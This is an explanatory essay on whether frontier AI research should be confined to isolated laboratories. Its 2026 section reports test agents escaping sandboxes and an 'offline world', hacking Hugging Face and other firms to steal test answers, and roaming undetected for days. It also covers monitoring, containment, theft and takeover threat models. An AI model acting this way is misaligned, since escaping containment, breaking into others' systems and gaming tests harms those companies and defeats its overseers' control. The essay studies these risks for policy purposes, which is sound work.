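# Should advanced AI research be confined to isolated laboratories, if superintelligence might be needed against climate change and asteroids?

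## The two arguments and the terms needed to judge them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) train their most capable systems in large data centres, then connect them to the internet, sell access to them or, in some cases, publish them for anyone to download. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI think this work should happen only in isolated laboratories, which restrict how the AI systems built and studied there connect to the outside through machines, people or products. They fear that a system could do irreversible harm if it escaped, a thief copied it or a company released it too early. Others reply that humanity needs much more capable AI soon because it may not cope unaided with dangers such as climate change and asteroid impacts. If they are right, a rule that slows AI down will also lead to deaths.

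### Terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the research that produces them. In March 2023 the term applied to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and an open letter asked for a six-month halt on anything more advanced. By late 2026 GPT-4 is far behind the best systems. *Special-purpose AI* does one kind of task. In *Opportunities in AI*, a talk at Stanford's business school, Andrew Ng (2023) gave the example of software that suggests routes to cargo ships, and said that ships following its advice burn about 10% less fuel. The proposal to confine AI research concerns frontier AI, which does not include ship-routing software.

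*Superintelligence* would be an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program can beat every grandmaster but can only play chess, whereas a superintelligence would have a similar lead in tax law, chemistry, engineering and most other subjects. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) uses a similar definition: a system that can rapidly learn to do far better than an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. He excludes tasks such as noughts and crosses, where people are already close to the best possible performance. He distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would learn to do such tasks about as well as an intelligent human, or better.

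Nobody has shown that a superintelligence exists. Frontier systems in late 2026 write software, solve hard mathematical problems and carry out long computer tasks with little help, but people still set their research goals, and no system has outdone the best specialists across nearly every field. Even the most alarmed insiders speak of superintelligence as something in the future. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, said that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, September 2026). Forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades. In December 2024 Nielsen guessed one to three decades, and called the guess weakly held. In July 2023 Ng put even AGI 30 to 50 years away, perhaps more. Both forecasts predate the systems of 2026.

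*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A call centre faces a similar problem when it pays staff for each finished call and they start hanging up on difficult customers, because the staff are doing what the pay scheme rewards rather than what the manager wanted. In an extreme case, an AI system asked to reduce carbon emissions might decide to wipe out the humans who cause them. Alignment alone would not make a system safe for everybody, since an aligned system may faithfully serve a user who wants to do harm. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not the system ever slips out of control.

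An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a third of the world's people would be the worst event in recorded history, but it would count as an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never rebuild.

*Background risk*, or state risk, is danger that accumulates for as long as we remain in our present state. *Transition risk*, or step risk, is danger that we incur once, by leaving that state. Imagine a family in winter whose house stands below an unstable slope, with one icy road out. Each night at home adds a little to the chance that the slope comes down on them. The drive is also dangerous, but they make it only once. If they wait for the thaw, the drive gets safer, but they spend more nights under the slope. The yearly chance of an asteroid impact is a background risk, and the danger of building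 and first using a superintelligence is a transition risk. People who want to do this slowly, in isolated laboratories, are in effect proposing to wait for the thaw. The harm that happens because a useful technology arrives later than it could have is called a *delay cost*.

### The argument for confinement

Set out step by step, the argument for isolated laboratories goes like this:

1. Frontier AI, and superintelligence above all, may do irreversible harm, up to human extinction.
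2. The harm is likelier when such systems have connections to the outside, when someone copies them, or when their developers release them.
3. Isolation lowers that chance.
4. The reduction is worth what isolation costs.
5. So developers should build the most capable AI systems only in isolated laboratories.

Many people who build AI accept that it may do irreversible harm. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Warnings in September 2026 were blunter. Coxon said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Fortune, Anthropic's head of alignment publicly agreed with him and put the chance of such an outcome within the next decade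 above 10%.

Nielsen describes two ways the harm could come about. In one, superintelligence speeds up science until an ordinary person or a small group can do catastrophic damage. They would need what he calls a "recipe for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions that someone with a typical education could follow to make, for example, a deadly pathogen. He knows of no such recipe today but expects that someone will eventually find one. In the other, the superintelligence itself takes over. Connections to other computers matter most for a takeover, because a system without them has fewer ways to act, and in 2026 AI agents under test did break into the systems of outside organisations. Copying and release matter most for misuse, because a developer can't recall a model once strangers have copies of it.

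Ng disputes nearly all of this. Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, worked through a rough estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next hundred years. He broke the catastrophe into three steps and gave each an upper limit:

- One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves killing everyone: less than 0.1%.
- The other leading systems fail to notice it or stop it: less than 1%.
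- The rogue system gains the means to kill every human being: less than 1%.

The product is one chance in ten million. Ng offered the calculation to illustrate a method and admitted that his assumptions were debatable, though he does believe the risk is vanishingly small. The calculation covers only takeover. On misuse, he argues separately that AI might advise someone trying to make bioweapons, but the laboratory work would remain very hard. He also disagrees about release. He points out that some of the most secure software is open for anyone to inspect, which lets people find and fix its flaws quickly, and he expects openly published AI to be safer for the same reason.

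A chance of one in ten million over a century and a chance of more than one in ten over a decade differ by a factor of at least a million. The usual kind of evidence may not close the gap. Ng complains that most arguments for extinction by AI amount to "it could happen", and says he can't refute them, just as he can't prove that our radio signals won't bring hostile aliens. Nielsen grants that sceptics may reasonably ask for a detailed scenario, but gives three reasons why they won't get a satisfying one. Any route to catastrophe that people can describe in detail today didn't take superhuman intelligence to find. A convincing argument would lead people to prevent the catastrophe it predicted. People who can imagine a workable route are sensibly reluctant to publish it.

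### The argument from need

The reply to confinement has the same shape:

1. Some threats to the planet, climate change and asteroid impacts among them, are grave.
2. People with ordinary tools will not meet those threats in time.
3. Superintelligence would.
4. Confining frontier AI to isolated laboratories would delay superintelligence or prevent it.
5. So confinement has a deadly cost of its own.

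"Ordinary tools" has to include special-purpose AI as well as telescopes, rockets and solar panels. Otherwise the argument would show only that some AI is useful, which hardly anyone on the other side denies.

Nielsen takes seriously a standing objection to the claim that superintelligence would deal with these threats. The objection is that science depends on observing a great many facts, some of them over long periods, as well as on deduction, so even an army of super-Einsteins might help surprisingly little. Nielsen himself thinks superintelligence would remove many of today's bottlenecks and greatly speed up research, but that new bottlenecks would then appear.

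The argument from need concludes that isolation has a drawback, which is weaker than concluding that research should not be isolated. A person could consistently believe that AI may do irreversible harm, that isolation would make that harm less likely, that the planet faces grave threats, and that only superintelligence would meet them in time. The two arguments conflict only over whether the reduction in risk outweighs the drawbacks of isolation, and the argument from need is meant to show that those drawbacks are much greater than advocates of confinement suppose.

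Jon Radoff, a games entrepreneur, made the case at length in 2023, in the week after the open letter. In *Existential Threats and Artificial Intelligence Solutions* he wrote that "the human species faces greater existential risks by not pursuing advanced artificial intelligence". He considered how AI could help with nuclear war, pandemics, biotechnology, climate change, asteroids, supervolcanoes and dangers from deep space. On climate change, he expected better models of the Earth and some help in negotiations between governments, but thought the greatest benefit would come from science and engineering, such as new battery materials, more efficient energy networks and better ways to store carbon. He cited DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which in 2016 had used AI to cut the cost of cooling data centres by 40%. He gave asteroids three sentences, writing that NASA already uses machine learning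 to find dangerous ones, that a Chinese institute is simulating impacts, and that if astronomers found an asteroid on course for the Earth, "AI can help us figure out a method to deflect it".

Ng made the argument more briefly at the end of his Stanford talk of 26 July 2023. He started and led Google Brain, one of Google's main AI research groups, so he has more standing in the field than most who make it. He said the "real extinction risk to humanity" lay in the next pandemic, in climate change "leading to a massive de-population of some parts of the planet" and, at much lower odds, in an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs. More intelligence in the world, he said, would be "a key part of the solution". If people want humanity to last another thousand years, he "would rather make AI go as fast as possible" than slow it down. His Senate statement makes the same point about climate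 change and pandemics but doesn't mention asteroids.

Neither man argued for exactly what the premises above require. Radoff wrote of "advanced artificial intelligence", but most of his examples are special-purpose tools that existed in 2023. Ng wanted AI in general to go faster, but thought that AGI, let alone superintelligence, was decades away. The depopulation of some parts of the planet would also be terrible, but it is not extinction. Both men had in mind a pause or regulation of the technology, not confinement to isolated laboratories. They did make the argument's central point, that slowing AI leaves people exposed to other dangers. A later version comes closer to the full claim. Benzinga reported in 2025 that Joscha Bach, a researcher on machine consciousness, sees civilisation's present safety as a temporary "bubble" and the scaling of intelligent machines as the only credible way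 to invent defences for the whole planet. The argument from need depends on the word "only", which Radoff and Ng didn't use.

### A ten-year delay

In his Senate statement, Ng said that anyone who studies how AI might raise some catastrophic risks should also model how it lowers others. That is hard to do without a specific length of delay, so it helps to assume that isolation would postpone superintelligence by ten years from the year somebody would otherwise have built it. The ten-year figure is arbitrary, and a real policy might cause a delay of two years or thirty. A policy that prevented superintelligence permanently would be a different case, because the wait would never end.

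During those ten years, astronomers go on searching for asteroids, engineers go on replacing coal plants, and special-purpose AI keeps improving. Background risk also keeps adding up. The delay cost is therefore only the part of the decade's harm, and of any later harm the decade sets in motion, that a superintelligence arriving on time would have prevented.

The benefit of isolation is a lower transition risk, if isolation and ten more years of alignment work do make the transition safer. The size of that benefit depends heavily on one's initial estimate of the risk. If Ng's one in ten million were the whole transition risk, isolation that removed all of it would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. For someone who starts from 10%, isolation that removed only a tenth of the risk would lower that chance by one in a hundred, which is 100,000 times as much.

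## Deciding how far to isolate the machines

The ten-year delay was only an assumption. How long isolation would delay frontier AI, and how much danger it would remove, depends on what developers would have to do. People who want AI "cut off" may mean anything from blocking a model's web browser to building a guarded compound in the desert. This section separates three degrees of isolation because they stop different things and differ widely in cost.

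*Offline training* means training a model with no access to the live internet. The computers may still be on the company's own network, and researchers may log in from an office in another city.

An *air gap* separates computers from all outside networks. In the strict sense the separation is physical, with no cable or radio link leading out, so anyone who wants to move a file has to carry it. Many people use the term more loosely. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* defines air gapping as physical or logical isolation. With logical isolation, the cables may still be there while software blocks the traffic. That software can have flaws, and frontier models have become very good at finding flaws in software. In an older post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI called "airgap" an underspecified term and said it preferred flexible controls that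 let AI systems work offline.

At a *sealed site*, guards also search people leaving, inspectors check equipment coming in, only a few employees can access the model's files, and reviewers read each result before it leaves the building.

| Hazard | Offline training | Air gap | Sealed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system acts on outside computers | Less likely during training; no change once the developer connects the finished model | Much less likely while the gap lasts, though a person can still carry something across | Less likely still, because checks cover what people carry |
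| Theft of the model | Little change, since thieves can still come in through the company network | Remote theft becomes very hard; an insider can still copy the files | Insider theft and tampered hardware become harder too |
| Misuse after release | No change | Postponed for as long as outsiders can't reach the model | Postponed in the same way, though a harmful result may get past the reviewers |
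| Competitive haste | No change | No change, or worse for a company that isolates alone | No change, or worse for a company that isolates alone |

Isolation of any degree does least to reduce the last two hazards, misuse and competitive haste. A developer that keeps a model behind an air gap for a year and then publishes it has only delayed misuse by a year. A company that slows itself down by isolating its machines will feel more pressure to skip precautions, because a rival may develop the technology first. Only an arrangement that also binds its rivals could remove that pressure, and the strictest version would put all frontier research in one facility.

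### The break-ins and pauses of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, people mostly argued about isolation in the abstract. That July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as *agents*, using tools and carrying out long tasks without a person approving each step. OpenAI had removed their usual guardrails for the test and kept them in a *sandbox*, a closed software environment intended to separate them from the internet. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*, the models, without being told to, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. They were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* reports that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, and Fortune's *OpenAI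 says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

The news led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real companies, as InfoCom reported in *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). A testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. Two of the three companies learned of the break-in only when Anthropic told them. Meta confirmed a similar case in August. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test, as Soares (2026) recounts in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

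Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. That would be an excellent record for most machinery, but a modern developer runs so many tests that it still produced three break-ins. The damage seems to have been small. But the argument for confinement is about failures that could be irreversible, and a developer would need a far lower rate of those.

OpenAI set out its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In this stage of training, a model takes a great many actions as it attempts tasks, and software rewards it for success.) Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking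 ability in the company's safety rules. It introduced stronger isolation, designed so that one breach alone would not give a model access to the internet. It also extended its automatic monitoring, which is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

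On 20 September another model got onto the internet during training. OpenAI paused frontier training again, assigned teams of its own agents to attack its defences, and restarted on 1 October. On 23 October it announced a new policy of running frontier training without internet access. Models would instead practise in what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a large stored copy of web pages in which they can search, browse and use applications. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company intends to keep this policy until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but hasn't said what those safeguards would need to be.

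Offline training had already failed once when OpenAI announced it as policy in October. According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the model that escaped on 20 September, five weeks before the announcement, escaped from the offline world. OpenAI strengthened the isolation during the pause, and reports that its attacking agents then "found no route to the internet they could easily exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This wording does not rule out a difficult route, or one that the monitors would notice. The agents also found other weaknesses, which OpenAI says it used to strengthen its defences. The evidence for offline training is therefore a real improvement in defences after an earlier failure, but the developer itself tested that improvement.

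Anthropic had also begun restricting its newest models' access to the open internet about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

### The scientists' letter and the replies to it

Ten days before OpenAI announced its policy, a group of AI and cybersecurity researchers had asked for something stricter. Their open letter of 13 October carries the names of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and of Stuart Russell, author of a standard textbook on the subject. They made three requests:

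1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable AI models should adopt high-assurance containment immediately, and should start by air gapping those models as the default.
2. An international body should standardise ways of containing and aligning models that allow more outside access than an air gap does, such as an internet connection. It should also keep a record of containment failures.
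3. Organisations should have to report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, and the incidents should eventually become public.

On the day of publication, more than 200 researchers had signed, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*. dpa-AFX soon counted 463 from 34 countries, and InfoCom counted 499 on 19 October. The number then seems to have levelled off, since Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026) still reported almost 500 on 24 October.

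In the first request, the signatories want developers to start with an air gap and move away from it as the international body works out safe ways of giving models more access. Signing therefore did not mean endorsing the permanent confinement of frontier AI to isolated laboratories. The request is still broad, because in 2026 "cyber-capable" models include general-purpose ones. The models that broke into companies were general-purpose models, or close relatives of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. A default that applies to every model able to find and exploit software flaws therefore covers more or less the whole frontier.

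The word "deploy" is also a problem, because a company can't sell online access to a model that has no connection to any outside network. The signatories seem to accept that some models will stay connected, and they want the developers of those models to weigh what a model may do against how hard its behaviour is to predict. The request is therefore strongest for training and testing, where a developer can disconnect a model without interrupting service to customers.

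Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and is much less worried about AI than they are, replied that the incidents were engineering failures. He has a good point, since in Anthropic's three cases somebody had left a connection open. The signatories partly agree with him. They accused the laboratories of irresponsible negligence and describe the break-ins both as a problem with how the models behaved and as a lapse in ordinary security practice that better test environments could have prevented.

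The disagreement is over whether these were only engineering failures, which better engineering should prevent, or whether the models are also dangerous in themselves. A calculator program would have stayed inside the same faulty sandbox, so the fault explains how the models could get out but not why they went on to break into other people's computers when no one had asked them to.

The engineering also has to keep improving, because the models do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July break-in, failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every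 run they completed. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. Even so, a sandbox that was good enough for July's models may not be good enough for December's. The Center for AI Safety thinks that robust containment will probably take years to build, and that AI is improving much faster than computer security. If so, better engineering is a sound answer in the long run but a weak one for the next few years. That is a fair argument for an air gap in the meantime, because a physical disconnection doesn't depend on software being free of exploitable mistakes.

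Unlike both, the European Commission holds that existing law is enough. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the EU's rules "fully fit for purpose" in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must assess and reduce the risks of their models, and those that don't may face large fines or a ban. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, object that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. That would be a serious gap, since the break-ins happened during testing. Regnier denies this, saying the EU can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

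If Regnier is right about the law, enforcement begins once a loss of control has had an effect. That is a reasonable way to deal with repairable harms, but it offers less protection against irreversible ones. The EU's AI Office, which would do the enforcing, has around 125 staff and has had enforcement powers over these rules only since August 2026. Benifei, who thinks the Act correctly foresaw the threat of rogue agents, says the office has nowhere near enough people.

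### The record of biological laboratories

People who want stronger containment often point to laboratories that handle dangerous germs. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have the government sort AI models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, modeled on the biosafety levels for pathogens and the hazard categories for nuclear facilities. At the highest of the four biosafety levels, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves fixed into a closed cabinet, and filters clean the air before it leaves the building.

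These laboratories have decades of experience, so their record is a useful guide to what careful people can achieve. Blacksell and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals and news reports for accidents at laboratories of every level. They found 309 people infected at work, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes. That is about 14 infections a year worldwide and an escape roughly every 16 months. The true figures must be higher, because many accidents never reach a journal or a newspaper.

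Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012) reviewed the reports that American laboratories had to file on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins between 2004 and 2010. They found 11 infections, none of which spread to anyone else. Roughly 10,000 people had permission to work with these agents, which gives a rate of between one and two infections per 10,000 workers per year.

Two cases show what the rarer failures look like. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox while working on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She is the last person known to have died of the disease. Her mother caught it from her and survived. Experts never agreed on how the virus had reached Parker, but the laboratory's containment was much weaker than a modern one's. In 2004 researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught SARS, a severe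 lung disease. Nine people fell ill in the outbreak, and the mother of one of the researchers died. Investigators suspected a batch of virus that staff had tried and failed to kill before using it in an ordinary laboratory. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by testing a model in a sandbox, missing a problem, and connecting the model to the internet in the belief that it is safe.

This record shows that expert staff working under strict rules still have accidents, though rarely. For most purposes that is good enough. The world tolerates smallpox research because accidents are rare and doctors can usually stop the disease from spreading when one happens.

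The comparison with AI fails in two important ways. First, a pathogen does not plan. A virus gets through a torn glove by luck, and if the glove is sound, it doesn't look for another. An AI agent can try one way out after another, as the agents that OpenAI sent against its own defences did. So the accident rate of past laboratories can't simply be applied to AI, because the rate depends on how capable the contained thing is, and AI's capabilities change from month to month.

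The other difference is that software can be copied for free. Health officials in Beijing could find the people who had met the patients and keep them at home until the danger had passed, but nobody can find and contain every copy of a stolen model.

AI is in some ways easier to contain than a pathogen. A frontier model needs a great deal of specialised hardware, so an escaped copy couldn't run just anywhere. Developers can also attack their own containment as often as they like, using the actual models they want to contain, and fix whatever breaks, which no one could responsibly do with smallpox. On balance, the comparison suggests that even good containment will sometimes leak. It doesn't show how often a sealed AI laboratory would leak, and our uncertainty about that grows as the models get more capable.

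### What each degree costs

The argument from need assumes that isolation slows progress, so it matters how much each degree of isolation would slow it. Offline training is the only degree for which a frontier developer has published even rough figures. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and its September pause eleven days, a total of 25 days, or less than 1% of the assumed ten years. Neither pause stopped everything, though OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also estimates that its ongoing monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, counting only the power needed to run models. The company would presumably want much of that monitoring whether or not its models were offline.

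Isolation may also make agents less skilled. Companies want agents that can book a flight or file a form on real websites, which change from day to day and respond in ways that a stored copy doesn't. TecnoAndroid notes that live browsing helps agents a good deal in developing their abilities. OpenAI says that the live internet isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation". OpenAI is in the best position to know, but it also had a decision to defend, and "most" implies that some tests do need a live connection. Any loss of skill would mainly affect agents that do errands online, and seems unlikely to delay research on batteries or asteroid orbits.

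An air gap is more disruptive because it hinders the researchers as well as the models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. InfoCom also quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who says that training draws on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments in which the models learn. At present, a researcher in San Francisco can alter a task, run it a thousand miles away and see the result the same morning. With a strict air gap, that researcher would have to live near the data centre or wait for somebody to carry the files.

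Adler doubted that the security gain would justify this burden for a company that did it alone. Such a company would fall behind rivals that don't air gap, while the public would remain exposed to the rivals' models. If every developer had to do it, each would still pay to move its staff, but none would fall behind the others. Adler's objection is therefore a strong argument against leaving each company to decide whether to air gap, but a much weaker one against a rule that applies to all of them.

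An air gap for training and testing need not cover all of a developer's work, which reduces the burden. The signatories are concerned about models that can hack, and a developer could put the riskiest tests behind a physical gap while most of its staff stayed where they were. OpenAI already sorts its work by risk. In August it required its strictest safeguards for work involving Astra or its specialised hacking models, moved its safety research into the new environments first, and allowed some smaller-scale training to continue. On the evidence of 2026, offline training is worth the burden even if the danger is fairly small, and a physical air gap for the most dangerous tests looks like a reasonable next step. Neither measure would plausibly delay superintelligence by ten years.

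Whether to use a sealed site is a harder decision. The main reason to want one is to prevent theft. The Financial Times reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* carries the report, which Reuters could not verify. The measures in place may stop ordinary criminals but not the best hackers working for a government. Anthropic had admitted much the same of itself in its August risk report, adding that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

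Theft can undo all the other precautions. A developer may keep its model offline, monitor everything the model does and decline to release it, but none of this restricts a thief who copies the files. In The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, says that keeping such thieves out would require isolation from external networks, tighter control of suppliers and limits on what employees can see. A laboratory that took these measures would be close to a sealed site. The article warns that they could slow the development and improvement of models, but gives no estimate of how much.

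The strictest isolation would do the most to prevent theft, but its drawbacks are also the least known. People who think a stolen frontier model would be a nuisance should probably stop at an air gap for dangerous tests, while those who think it could help kill millions have good reason to want a sealed site and accept a delay of unknown length. It is a separate question whether a laboratory sealed that tightly could still do anything useful for the rest of the world.

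### Rules at the end of 2026

Through November and early December the pressure was for tighter control, and OpenAI's offline policy appears to have stayed in place. On 30 November the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic separately repeated their calls for stricter rules, as Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. Both pointed to their companies' decisions to pause the testing and release of models, which were voluntary and could be reversed at any time.

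American law does not require developers to isolate their models. In *United States*, a survey of the new requirements, the lawyer Tam describes several proposals in Congress for audits, incident reports and ways of shutting systems down, none of which has passed. Some states have gone further. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. A developer could meet these duties to disclose information and submit to checks while keeping its models connected to the internet.

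On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations, which Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes. The panel wants state officials to be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. It also recommends cutting the time for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring large developers to show that they can switch off their models. A shutdown order is useful only if someone notices the problem in time, and in July OpenAI's agents were loose for days before the company noticed. The recommendations are not law, and the legislature would have to turn them into bills.

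The proposal closest to compulsory isolation is meant to stop the theft of AI models. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin argues that it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing models from American companies, and that nobody in either party likes this. Congress could require the companies to fix the problem before they train anything more powerful. Such a rule would push developers towards sealed sites without mentioning them, and it would apply to all American developers at once, which answers part of Adler's objection. It would need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats. President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes.

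## Deciding whether to confine the whole field to one facility

Even a rule that Congress imposed on every American developer would not bind developers abroad, and a system that escaped in another country could do harm everywhere. Isolating only one of several laboratories helps little. Suppose five developers build frontier AI, each with an independent 2% chance per year of irreversibly losing control of a system. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one developer eliminates its own risk by isolating its laboratory, the total falls only to 7.8%. Its customers and researchers may then move to the other four, which speed up and take more shortcuts. If that raises the risk at each from 2% to 2.5%, the total returns to 9.6%.

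This is the reasoning behind *single-facility proposals*, plans to allow frontier AI research in one jointly governed facility and forbid it everywhere else. With only one developer, at 2% a year, the total would also be 2% a year. The proposals differ a good deal on who would run the facility and how to enforce the ban elsewhere.

### The main designs

*We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023) brought the idea to a wide audience through the Financial Times. Ian Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and later chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute. He described a race in which at least eight organisations were raising $20 billion, and many of those involved privately admitted that they had no way to slow down together. He proposed what Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, calls the "Island model". Experts from many countries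 would work on superintelligence in one highly secure, air-gapped facility. Governments would outlaw all other attempts to build it, and companies could sell the results only after the experts had shown them to be safe. Hogarth had little room in a newspaper essay to explain how this would be enforced, and later writers tried to do so.

The strictest version comes from Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would have four characteristics:

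- *Exclusive*: it would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.
- *Safety-focused*: its task would be to build AI as safely as possible, even if that took longer.
- *Secure*: it would be among the most heavily protected sites on Earth.
- *Collective*: its member countries would support it together and share what it produced.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed combining a laboratory with an inspectorate. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) summarises a version in which an international agency would check how countries used large amounts of computing power, and one scientific megaproject would carry out all frontier training. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) changed the megaproject to a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading Western companies.

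A more recent plan, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) by the research organisation Forethought, is partly modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many specifics to be wrong.

| | MAGIC | Belfield's partnership | "Intelsat for AGI" |
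|---|---|---|---|
| Who may work there | Vetted experts from member countries | American and allied companies, under American security rules | Staff of one or more AI companies that win the contract |
| Who may not build frontier AI | Everyone else in the world | No outright ban, but rivals can't buy enough of the newest chips | Everyone else in member countries, and in other countries that want good standing |
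| How members check compliance | Cloud providers block large training runs; members verify one another and control chip exports | An inspection agency, a chip registry and audits | Trade penalties for countries that carry on; shared off-switches for the project itself |
| Who receives the results | All member countries, after safety checks | Participating countries and companies, with the United States first | Investors, plus cheap restricted access and some equity for countries in good standing |

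MAGIC's ban would begin at 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up a training run. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, twenty times as many, so the limit would have barred anyone outside the consortium from training a product that was already on sale. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes one by Bilge that would reserve everything above 10²³ operations for a joint laboratory and forbid even the laboratory to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Frontier developers have since gone well past that upper limit.

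A fixed limit also goes out of date, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the limit would have to come down in response. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a limit of 10²⁴ has to fall to about 10²¹ within ten years. That is half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, a training run that Belfield prices at between $10,000 and $100,000. A ban that at first affected only a few giant companies would then apply to anyone with that much money to spend.

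Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, avoids this problem by basing the limits on risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a scheme of his in which anyone may develop models up to a "tolerable" level of risk, and only a joint international laboratory may go higher. Nobody may build anything above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety controls exist. These limits don't go out of date, but somebody has to judge how dangerous a model will be before it is trained, and developers often discover what a model can do only afterwards. In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) considered how countries that chose to cooperate might run such a laboratory. They modelled its operations and decision-making on the highest-level biological laboratories, and included plans for protecting the AI systems from theft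 and for responding if the research revealed a global threat.

Belfield relies on chips because so few companies can make them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59. In his plan, the newest chips would go first, and perhaps eventually only, to the partnership. When the next generation arrived, the partnership would sell its old chips to licensed companies, which could build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to ordinary power stations, which inspectors monitor.

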